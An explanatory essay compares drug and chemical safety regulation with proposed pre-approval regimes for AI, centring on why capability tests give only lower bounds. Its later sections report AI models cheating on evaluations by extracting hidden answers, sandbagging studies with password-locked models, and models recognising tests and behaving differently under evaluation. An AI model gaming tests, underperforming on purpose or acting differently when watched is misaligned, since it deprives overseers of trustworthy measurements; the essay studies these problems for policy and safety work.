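# Where drug and chemical safety regulation fits AI capabilities and where it does not: the burden of proof

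## How drug and chemical law assigns the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence, to what standard, and what happens if the evidence is missing. Most goods can be sold without permission, and a court or agency steps in only when somebody can show that they did harm. For new medicines, the burden falls on the producer. In the United States, the European Union and dozens of other jurisdictions, a company must first produce evidence that a new drug is safe and effective, and a regulator then decides whether it can be sold. Makers of pesticides, and in the European Union makers of many industrial chemicals, bear a similar burden.

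Researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed the same arrangement for the most capable AI systems since about 2016, and far more often since 2023. Developers could not release a system until they had shown that it was safe enough. Whether this could work depends on which features of drugs and chemicals make the arrangement possible, and on whether AI shares them.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

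Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. A hazard is a substance's capacity to cause harm, however it is used. Exposure is how much of the hazard reaches people, by what route and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that results when the two combine. A bottle of bleach is a hazard even in a locked cupboard, but it poses almost no risk there and a considerable risk within a toddler's reach. The European Commission's scientific committees define risk assessment as an evaluation of how likely and how severe an adverse effect is "following exposure under defined conditions". On that definition, a substance's risk can be given only for a stated use.

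The dose-response relationship describes how harm changes with exposure. As the dose rises, more individuals react, or the same individuals react more severely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains how regulators use this relationship in *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993). For most kinds of harm other than cancer, EPA assumes a threshold dose below which there is essentially no effect, because the body repairs and compensates for damage, and an organ may have so many cells doing the same job that a large share must die before anyone notices. EPA treats cancer differently because a few molecular events in a single cell might be enough to start it, in which case even a tiny dose carries some small probability of harm. Where a threshold exists, regulators aim to keep exposure below the threshold of the most sensitive people in the population.

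### Working out one limit

Suppose a company feeds a chemical to groups of rats for most of their lives, at daily doses of 0, 10 and 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rats on 50 develop liver damage, but the rats on 10 fare no worse than the rats on 0. Ten milligrams per kilogram a day is then the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in the experiment at which the scientists find no significant increase in harm.

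Nobody sets the limit for people at 10, for two reasons. Humans may be more sensitive than rats, so the assessor allows a factor of 10 for differences between species. Some humans are more sensitive than others, so the assessor allows another factor of 10 for differences between people. Multiplied together, they make an uncertainty factor of 100:

10 mg/kg a day ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg a day

EPA calls the result the reference dose. For a 70-kilogram adult, it is 7 milligrams a day. Next, the assessor estimates exposure. If people take in 0.02 mg/kg a day from food and water together, their exposure is a fifth of the reference dose and the regulator has little cause for concern. If they take in 0.5 mg/kg a day, their exposure is five times the reference dose, and officials will closely examine the study, the exposure estimate and the benefits of the chemical before setting a legal limit.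 The reference dose is only one factor in that decision, and the same chemical can have different legal limits under different statutes.

The calculation also produces a lower limit when the evidence is poorer. In EPA's example, scientists dose rats for only 90 days and find a NOAEL of 5 mg/kg a day. Because the study was short, the assessor adds a third factor of 10, bringing the total divisor to 1,000, then reduces it to 800 because each group had 250 animals, an unusually large number. The reference dose is about 0.006 mg/kg a day. If the lowest dose tested had already caused harm and the assessor had to start from 25, a fourth factor of 10 would have lowered the reference dose to 0.003. EPA remarked that an extra factor for an incomplete database can serve "as an incentive to others to generate the appropriate data".

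The resulting figures are less exact than the arithmetic makes them look. EPA conceded that the original choice of factors of ten seems to have been "rather arbitrary", though later analysis of toxicity data gave it some support, and it described the result as a "soft" estimate that might be off by a factor of ten. The method also assumes that a dose too low to cause the most sensitive effect is too low to cause any other. An experiment with few animals can easily miss an effect that a larger one would catch, so a weak study may set the NOAEL too high. Assessors can partly correct for this by adding a factor for a thin database, and EPA now also allows them to start from a benchmark value instead of the NOAEL. Both corrections rely on long experience of how much rats and people tend to differ.

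### From animal tests to the pharmacy

People take drugs on purpose, unlike contaminants, so a drug's maker can test it on people after testing it on animals. According to *Step 3*, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guide to clinical research, the developer must file an Investigational New Drug application before any human trial. The application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, trial plans and any existing human data. FDA then has 30 days to review it. Officials can let the trial go ahead or, in rare cases, place it on "clinical hold", for instance when volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or when the application contains too little information about the risks.

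The human trials run in phases, and each is larger than the last:

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
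| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Safety in wider use | |

Multiplied together, those percentages leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1. A company whose drug gets through Phase 3 submits a dossier with the results of every trial, and FDA's physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists use it to decide whether to approve the drug. Little in the dossier surprises them because, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether drug-style approval suits AI, the regulator sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company does. After approval, FDA can order further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of adverse events, demand a change to the label or take the drug off the market.

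### Five choices inside one burden of proof

A legislature that writes a rule shifting the burden of proof makes five decisions, and it can change one without changing the others. People who talk about shifting the burden usually think of it as a single change.

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the official compilation of federal statutes, a drug applicant must submit "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and effective. The company has the substance, the money and most of the knowledge, so it can produce this evidence more easily than the regulator can. The requirement also creates knowledge that would not otherwise exist. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski for the point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies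 a reason to find out. The alternative is for officials to look for the dangers themselves. In *An FDA for AI?* (2023), Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Justin Hendrix that this was happening at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute. The government's testers had secured early access to new models but had to find the risks themselves, so the burden stayed on the regulator.

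American law requires "substantial evidence" as the standard of proof for a drug's effectiveness. The statute, as quoted by the Fourth Circuit in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Safety has no fixed threshold because officials weigh harm against benefit, so a cancer drug that can damage the heart may still be worth approving. Developers and FDA can agree on a trial's design in advance. The U.S. Code then bars changes once testing has begun, unless both sides agree in writing or a senior official identifies a substantial new scientific issue. This stops a company from choosing its measure of success after seeing the data.

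FDA has also changed how much evidence it expects, but companies still have to produce it. For years the agency told developers to bring two large controlled trials. In February 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague announced that one would be enough by default, and former officials objected to how they had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The agency issued a draft guidance on 22 June, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026). The draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, describes how one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence can meet the statutory test, and it will replace guidance from 1998 once finalized.

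In drug law, the regulated unit (what an approval covers) is a molecule made in a stated way for a stated use. The application must list every component, give the full composition and describe the manufacturing methods, and FDA has checked only the claims for the conditions of use on the label. A patient who takes the tablet ten years later takes the same substance as the trial patients did.

The default rule is what the law permits while evidence is absent or unclear. For drugs, the default was at first to allow sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require companies to prove that their drugs were safe. After a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 patients, Congress passed a new act in 1938 that for the first time required evidence of safety before sale. Sale was still the default,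 because an application took effect automatically after a set period unless FDA refused it. In 1962 Congress reversed the default by requiring FDA's express approval before sale, and it also required companies to prove effectiveness. EPA's reference dose is a milder response to missing evidence, since thin toxicity data lead to a tighter limit on exposure but the chemical may well stay in use.

The last question is how long the proof stays valid. An American drug approval stands until FDA withdraws it. Later trials and reports of side effects are supposed to supply new evidence, but this is the weakest part of the system in practice. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to, or 31%. Once a drug is on the market, the regulator has lost most of its leverage.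 The system can tolerate this weakness because the molecule does not change, and what remains to be learned concerns rarer side effects and longer use.

### What approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell call this arrangement approval regulation, in which a regulator uses the results of required tests to decide whether to allow a product. It needs both the tests and the power to refuse. A government can require test results without the power to block a product, as the United States did for some AI models under a 2023 executive order, or license entry to a market without requiring experiments. Together, the two give a company reason to test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than the company's. Drug makers also have reason to behave well because the newest drugs earn the most and the same officials must approve each one.

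The two authors then list the conditions that make the regime workable for medicines. The first is that the regulator must have something definite to approve. Drug law meets this condition with legal categories such as "investigational new drug" and "new molecular entity", which define the molecule as the regulated unit. A comparable category covers the riskiest medical devices.

Officials must also be able to find the company. Drug development is expensive, and a developer who wants a patent has to come forward and claim the molecule, so regulators generally know who is working on what. Companies subcontract much of the work, but one "sponsor" still prepares the dossier and is responsible for it.

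Carpenter and Ezell use the liver to illustrate drug testing. Many drugs place heavy demands on it, so researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades. They know what to measure, can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, and know how the damage can progress, up to transplant or death. Although an infinite number of problems could in theory arise with a new drug, the list is "usually quite manageable" in practice, and trials enrol enough people to study most of these problems with ordinary statistics.

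Two more conditions are that regulators can see when a drug is being tested and that new drugs are hard to sell in secret. Tests are visible because FDA registers every drug under study in the United States, and because trials run in hospitals and clinics that have their own overseers and often receive public funding. Secret sales are hard because patients want their insurers to pay, and insurers pay for listed products from recognised providers. There are exceptions, such as nutritional supplements and cannabis that people grow for their own health.

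The final condition is an industry that officials can keep track of. There are many drug companies, but not unmanageably many, and only a few work on any one disease. Physicians, who police their own profession to a degree, stand between the product and the patient. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may need something close to an oligopoly, but they say no one has proved it.

The law itself helps create several of these conditions. Registration makes trials visible, patents encourage companies to operate openly, and the statute defines what counts as a new drug. AI might therefore meet some conditions it now fails once governments start to regulate it, which is why the authors present their doubts about an "FDA for AI" as provisional.

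### Where the "FDA for AI" came from

The phrase "an FDA for algorithms" goes back at least to the lawyer Andrew Tutt, whose *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016) compared complex drugs with "black-box" algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to follow. Tutt thought the crises of the FDA's first century resembled those that dangerous algorithms might cause. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell later made a similar case and wanted scrutiny to vary with the stakes, just as the FDA has more power over pharmaceuticals than over nutritional supplements.

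The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", along with tests that models would have to pass before release and independent audits. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a frequent critic of the industry, proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Opponents of licensing, many of them libertarians, objected within weeks. By the end of the year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) had developed the idea into a detailed plan that would require approval for general-purpose models and, in high-risk areas, a second approval for products built on them.

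These proposals share a name but differ in what they would regulate. Altman's licence would cover a development effort, Marcus's review a deployment, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's approval a model and sometimes also a product. They also set different standards. Altman spoke of dangerous capabilities that a model must be shown to lack, while Marcus spoke of weighing harm against benefit, which is much closer to what the FDA does.

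### Models, weights and capability evaluations

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers train a language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, by running it on enormous quantities of text and adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The Ada Lovelace Institute and others use the term "foundation model" for a model that can do a wide range of general tasks and on which other companies build products. Users usually interact with a model through scaffolding, which is software such as tools, memory and control loops that lets the model do more.

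Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are ordinary computer files, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and offer a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's computers and which users reach over a network. Others publish the weights as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Both kinds can be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller body of data to change what the model knows or how it behaves. Developers also add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output.

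A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when used well, rather than what it usually does. Testers set tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and score the results. Some evaluations use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to draw out dangerous or forbidden behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. In toxicological terms, a capability evaluation is a study of hazard, and it doesn't show how many people would use the capability or for what. The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that the testers put in, so a model that fails a task in one laboratory may pass it in another.

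## Toxicity is measured, capability has to be elicited

A toxicologist who suspects that a chemical damages the liver can feed it to rats and examine their livers afterwards. She has to choose the animal, the dose and the duration, but the chemical then acts without further input. A language model produces nothing until somebody gives it an input, and its output depends on the wording, the tools it can use and how long it may run. Elicitation means bringing out the model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), lists the usual methods. Testers write prompts that push the model to plan or to split a task into steps. They connect it to a command line or the internet, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI calls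 this "part science, part craft" and cites research estimating that the gain is comparable to using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the abilities a test brought out of a model and those a determined user could bring out. A developer who bears the burden of proof may have to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is very hard when the gap is large.

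### Why a test score is a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability. Under this definition it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt may exist that nobody has found.

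The definition leaves out users who can fine-tune the model, so for a regulator it helps to fix the user's means first. Let *m* stand for a method, meaning a complete recipe of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time, and let S(*m*) be the model's score on a task when somebody follows that recipe. Let A(B) be the set of all methods that a user with budget B can carry out, where B covers money, skill and time. The model's capability for that user is the best score over the whole set:

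C(B) = max S(*m*), over every *m* in A(B)

The testers try a much smaller set of methods, T, and report the best score they find:

Ĉ = max S(*m*), over every *m* in T

If the user could have carried out everything that the testers tried, the testers' best score cannot be higher than the user's:

Ĉ ≤ C(B)

The elicitation gap is C(B) − Ĉ. It is never negative, and the testers cannot calculate it, because they do not know C(B).

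Suppose a regulator decides that a model is dangerous if it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The testers get 20% with careful prompts and 35% after they add a command line, so they report 35%. A user then fine-tunes the model on some solved examples and gets 60%. If the testers had scored 55%, they would have shown that the model is dangerous, because anyone could repeat what they did, but their 35% shows that it is below the threshold only if they tried about as hard as the user would.

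The inequality fails if the testers can do things that the user cannot. Testers often work with a "helpful-only" model, a version without trained refusals, so their score may overstate what someone with only the public version could do. A single high score may also be luck. C(B) rises with B because a larger budget can only add methods, so any statement of a model's capability has to say for whom. AISI uses elicitation experiments to estimate what attackers with different technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power could get out of a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration.

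Safety decisions need an upper bound on what a model might do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, defines elicitation as a procedure that produces such a bound for a given deployment. A test by itself gives only a lower bound, and turning that into an upper bound requires an argument that the testers were at least as capable as the people whose behaviour they are predicting.

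### Two scores for one model

The gap can be very large, and the people who run a test may not notice it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, and the score compares the model's efficiency with a typical person's. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives results for the same model in two harnesses, the scaffolding that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grows long.

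| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and the best in the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000. A larger budget would therefore not have closed this gap, at least not along the lines that ARC Prize tried. The set T did not include the better method, which was also cheaper.

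OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model a few weeks before. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once engineers switched on the two features. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra also support this finding.

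ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same plain interface, which makes comparisons fair. But measuring what users can do with a model requires the highest score they can reach, and many of them work with the provider's features switched on. Even journalists who follow the subject have confused the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, to two different harnesses, and admits that TNW had printed it too. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. These scores come from puzzle games, and the gap between harnesses may not be the same size on dangerous tasks.

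### When a test scores too high

A positive result proves a capability only if the model got it by doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding.

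The time horizon depends on how METR treats those runs. METR normally counts them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them leaves several of the longest tasks without data and gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust.

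None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that finds the answer key has shown some skill at breaking into things, but not that it can write the software. It might still have written the software honestly if the shortcut had been closed, so the result doesn't show that it lacks the ability. METR also suspects that the prompts in its scaffolding and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, in which case the testers' own choices partly cause the behaviour that spoils their measurement.

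### An agreed end to testing

Toxicologists could also keep testing indefinitely, with higher doses and more animals, but they have agreed on when to stop. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes test guidelines that its members' regulators accept. In a typical repeated-dose study, the laboratory gives groups of rats at least three different doses for 90 days and aims for a top dose that causes some toxicity without killing the animals. If a "limit dose" of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day does no harm, and related chemicals give no cause for concern, the laboratory can skip the full study.

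For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit dose corresponds to 70 grams a day, more than almost anyone consumes of anything except food. Dividing it by the usual uncertainty factor of 100 still allows 700 milligrams a day. Finding no harm at the limit dose does not prove that a substance is harmless at every dose, and the OECD makes an exception where human exposure calls for a higher one. The convention works because dose is a single quantity and there is a limit to how much a person will swallow. It also gives companies a burden of proof they can meet, since testing up to the limit dose satisfies the rule. An AI developer who had to rule out every possible method of using a model could never finish.

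Computing budget is the part of elicitation that most resembles dose. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), researchers gave AI agents increasingly large budgets, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required 50 million. On public software-engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. For the newest models, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of hacking task that an agent completes 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14.

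AISI describes capability as a curve over token budget, much like a dose-response curve, and treats the score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. A fixed budget becomes too small for the hardest tasks first, because the tokens a task needs grow roughly in line with the time it would take a skilled person. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take that person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. No model completed one simulated network attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached 30 million tokens.

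An agreed stopping point for elicitation could be where a larger budget no longer improves the score. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still complete harder tasks as its budget grows. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, and AISI thinks extra compute helps little where an agent can't check its own work. METR (2026) similarly writes in a July note that a raw score is enough if it hardly changes with spending, and that otherwise the measure has to include the budget.

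A flat curve is weaker evidence than a limit-dose test that finds no toxicity, though, because the curve applies to only one harness. Testers who found that Astra plateaued in the Standard harness would still have been wrong about the other one. Tokens also get cheaper, so a criminal may soon be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford this year, whereas the amount of a chemical that a person can swallow does not grow over time.

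METR (2024) proposed a different stopping rule, based on why a model fails. The testers practise on one set of tasks and keep another for the final score. They sort the failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a prompt cut short by a bug, don't reflect the model's ability, and the testers must fix all of them. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea, have no obvious remedy, but the testers should try to fix them. Tradeoffs are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. The testers may stop once they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. Then they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and it called its recommendations "somewhat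 informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR did have some evidence that testers can bring out most of a model's capability. In a companion experiment, METR (2024) gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 moderately easy tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the raw model solved 5% and the version OpenAI had trained further solved 30%. METR's staff then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically after competent training. This experiment supports a more modest claim than the one *Frontier Lag* credits to METR, that on some tasks elicitation matters far more than the version of the model. The experiment is also old, and its GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens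 a task, while AISI's results suggest that newer models keep gaining at budgets many times larger.

Redwood Research would compare people instead. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists probably would too. No team can represent the whole machine-learning research community this way, because that community keeps inventing new methods. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but this helps only while the model stays on the developer's own servers. An agreed stopping point for elicitation based on this comparison would apply to a named class of attacker and would expire, whereas a rat study at the limit dose stays valid for decades.

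### Experiments with hidden abilities

Since nobody knows a model's true capability, it is hard to tell how well elicitation works. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

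Their tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding faults in code. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples usually restored most of the hidden performance. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a weaker model helped much less, and performance stayed below its true level however many the researchers added. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of giving the model examples to copy. It recovered most of the programming ability but did badly in mathematics, because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

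Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned the method into a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it performs below its ability in a test. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. Another team, which did not know which two, spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still fewer than guessing would be expected to get.

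In the same experiment, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model to full performance. The testers could not reliably identify the sandbaggers this way, because the training sometimes improved the honest models too. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is does not need to tell the two apart, since the higher score is the relevant one in either case. But training on examples from other tests did not help, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

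Taylor and colleagues built all their models from one open-weight model and used only tests with clear right answers. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for other reasons. Both studies also needed someone who could supply a correct answer, or at least recognise one. Redwood Research points out that a model's best strategy may differ from a human's. On one research test, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, and a model trained on human examples might do worse than one left to its own methods. A model's abilities would matter most where they exceed those of every tester, but then there will be no good example to train it on.

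### A model may recognise the test

A molecule acts on a liver in the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but a model's output depends on everything in its input, and a test often looks different from ordinary use. The task may be unusually tidy, or the files may have names that only a tester would choose. If the model responds to these signs, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour afterwards.

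METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol but did not publish a rate. Taylor and colleagues cite several studies, some using contrived situations, in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation or adjusted their performance to match a weaker system's. Together these reports show that current models can recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. How often this happens in tests of dangerous abilities is much less clear, and a rate from one set of tests would probably not hold for another.

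Nothing in METR's account suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol hid its abilities, and the cheating mostly raised its score. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Redwood Research argued that language models at the time could barely reason their way to deliberate sandbagging, and METR's observations weaken that argument for newer models. A sandbagging model's scores might also fall below the expected trend, but Redwood Research concedes that trends in many capabilities may be too unpredictable for this to be much evidence.

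Other regulated products have also behaved differently during tests. Greenblatt and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, and an investigator could in principle find and read it. A model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find this behaviour by reading the weights.

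### Thalidomide and the wrong animal

The contrast between measuring and eliciting looks less sharp in the history of drug testing. In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The company had found no lethal dose in rodents, even at very high doses, and it advertised the drug as exceptionally safe. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in late 1961, thousands of children had severe malformations of the arms and legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at FDA, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which kept it from taking effect automatically.

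When researchers later gave thalidomide to pregnant animals, rats and mice mostly did not develop the limb defects, but monkeys and some breeds of rabbit did. Biologists have since traced much of this variation to small differences between species in the proteins the drug acts on. The drug had been hazardous all along, but tests in rodents mostly did not reveal it. In the terms used above, testing in rabbits was a method outside the set T.

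The standard safety calculation would not have helped, because its uncertainty factor does not protect against a harm that the test animals barely show. If rats had shown no harm at the limit dose of 1,000 mg/kg a day, an assessor would have divided that by an uncertainty factor of 100 to get a safe dose of 10 mg/kg a day. A single 100-milligram tablet gives a 60-kilogram woman less than 2 mg/kg, and doses of that size damaged embryos.

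So a toxicity test also gives a lower bound on hazard, and AI differs from drugs here in degree, though the difference is large. After thalidomide, regulators began to ask for tests of harm to the embryo in two species, usually the rat and the rabbit. That closed most of the gap between measured and actual hazard, because mammals differ in a limited number of ways. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the list of things that can go wrong with a drug is manageable. This is partly because regulators added such tests, each after a failure. New methods of using a model appear much faster than new test species, and a new method can apply immediately to models that testers have already cleared.

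A model that recognises a test poses a different kind of problem. Tests in rats were misleading about thalidomide, but tests in rabbits would have revealed the danger, and the drug could not change its effects in response to being tested. More tests can find a hazard that earlier tests missed, but they help less if a model changes its behaviour when tested, since it may do the same in each additional test.

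### What developers' frameworks do about the gap

The leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out dangerous levels of capability and the corresponding protective measures. Most acknowledge the elicitation gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores them partly on whether they justify their elicitation as thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. One company scored 50% on this criterion. The company commits in its framework to prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the use of tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but it offers no evidence that these are enough and does not specify how hard an attacker might try.

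The order of steps in that company's framework is another weakness. The in-depth evaluations, with the promised elicitation, follow only if preliminary ones "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. A model that scores badly because nobody has tried very hard to elicit its abilities could therefore leave the process at the first step, as if a drug company had cancelled the 90-day study because the rats looked well after a week.

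METR's 2024 protocol adds a safety margin to the measured score to cover capability that the developer might add before the next evaluation, or that outsiders might add if they stole the weights. The testers must state that they think the margin is large enough. This is the closest thing in AI to an uncertainty factor. Toxicologists base their factors of ten on decades of comparisons between rats and people, whereas METR's experiment with GPT-4 was an early attempt to find out how large such a margin should be. As with the factor of 100 in the case of thalidomide, a margin can cover ordinary improvements and still miss a method that nobody has thought of.

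METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its estimate of the model's time horizon, somewhere between 11 hours and 270, was too imprecise to support that conclusion, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR may well have been right, but FDA could respond to a drug trial this inconclusive by refusing approval until the company ran another. METR had no such power, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions and says readers should not mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

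## Harms seen in trials and harms that have never happened

Even a perfect capability test would measure only hazard. A drug regulator also needs to know how often a drug harms the people who take it. Companies find out by giving the drug to people and counting the harms. This works for liver damage because, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, doctors know about it, can detect it and see it often enough. Injured liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, so a routine blood test can detect the damage, often before the patient feels ill.

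### What zero cases prove

A trial may find no case at all of the harm that worries the regulator. Let *p* be the true chance that the drug harms a given patient, and *n* the number of patients. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases satisfies

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

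If none of 3,000 patients suffers the harm, the rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. With 300 patients, the limit is only 1 in 100.

Investigators plan studies around this rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of an inhaled painkiller that aimed for 1,250 patients, because finding no liver problems among them would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The investigators expected about 16 liver problems among these patients, so they added a comparison group to show whether the drug was responsible. The rule also works only if somebody would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

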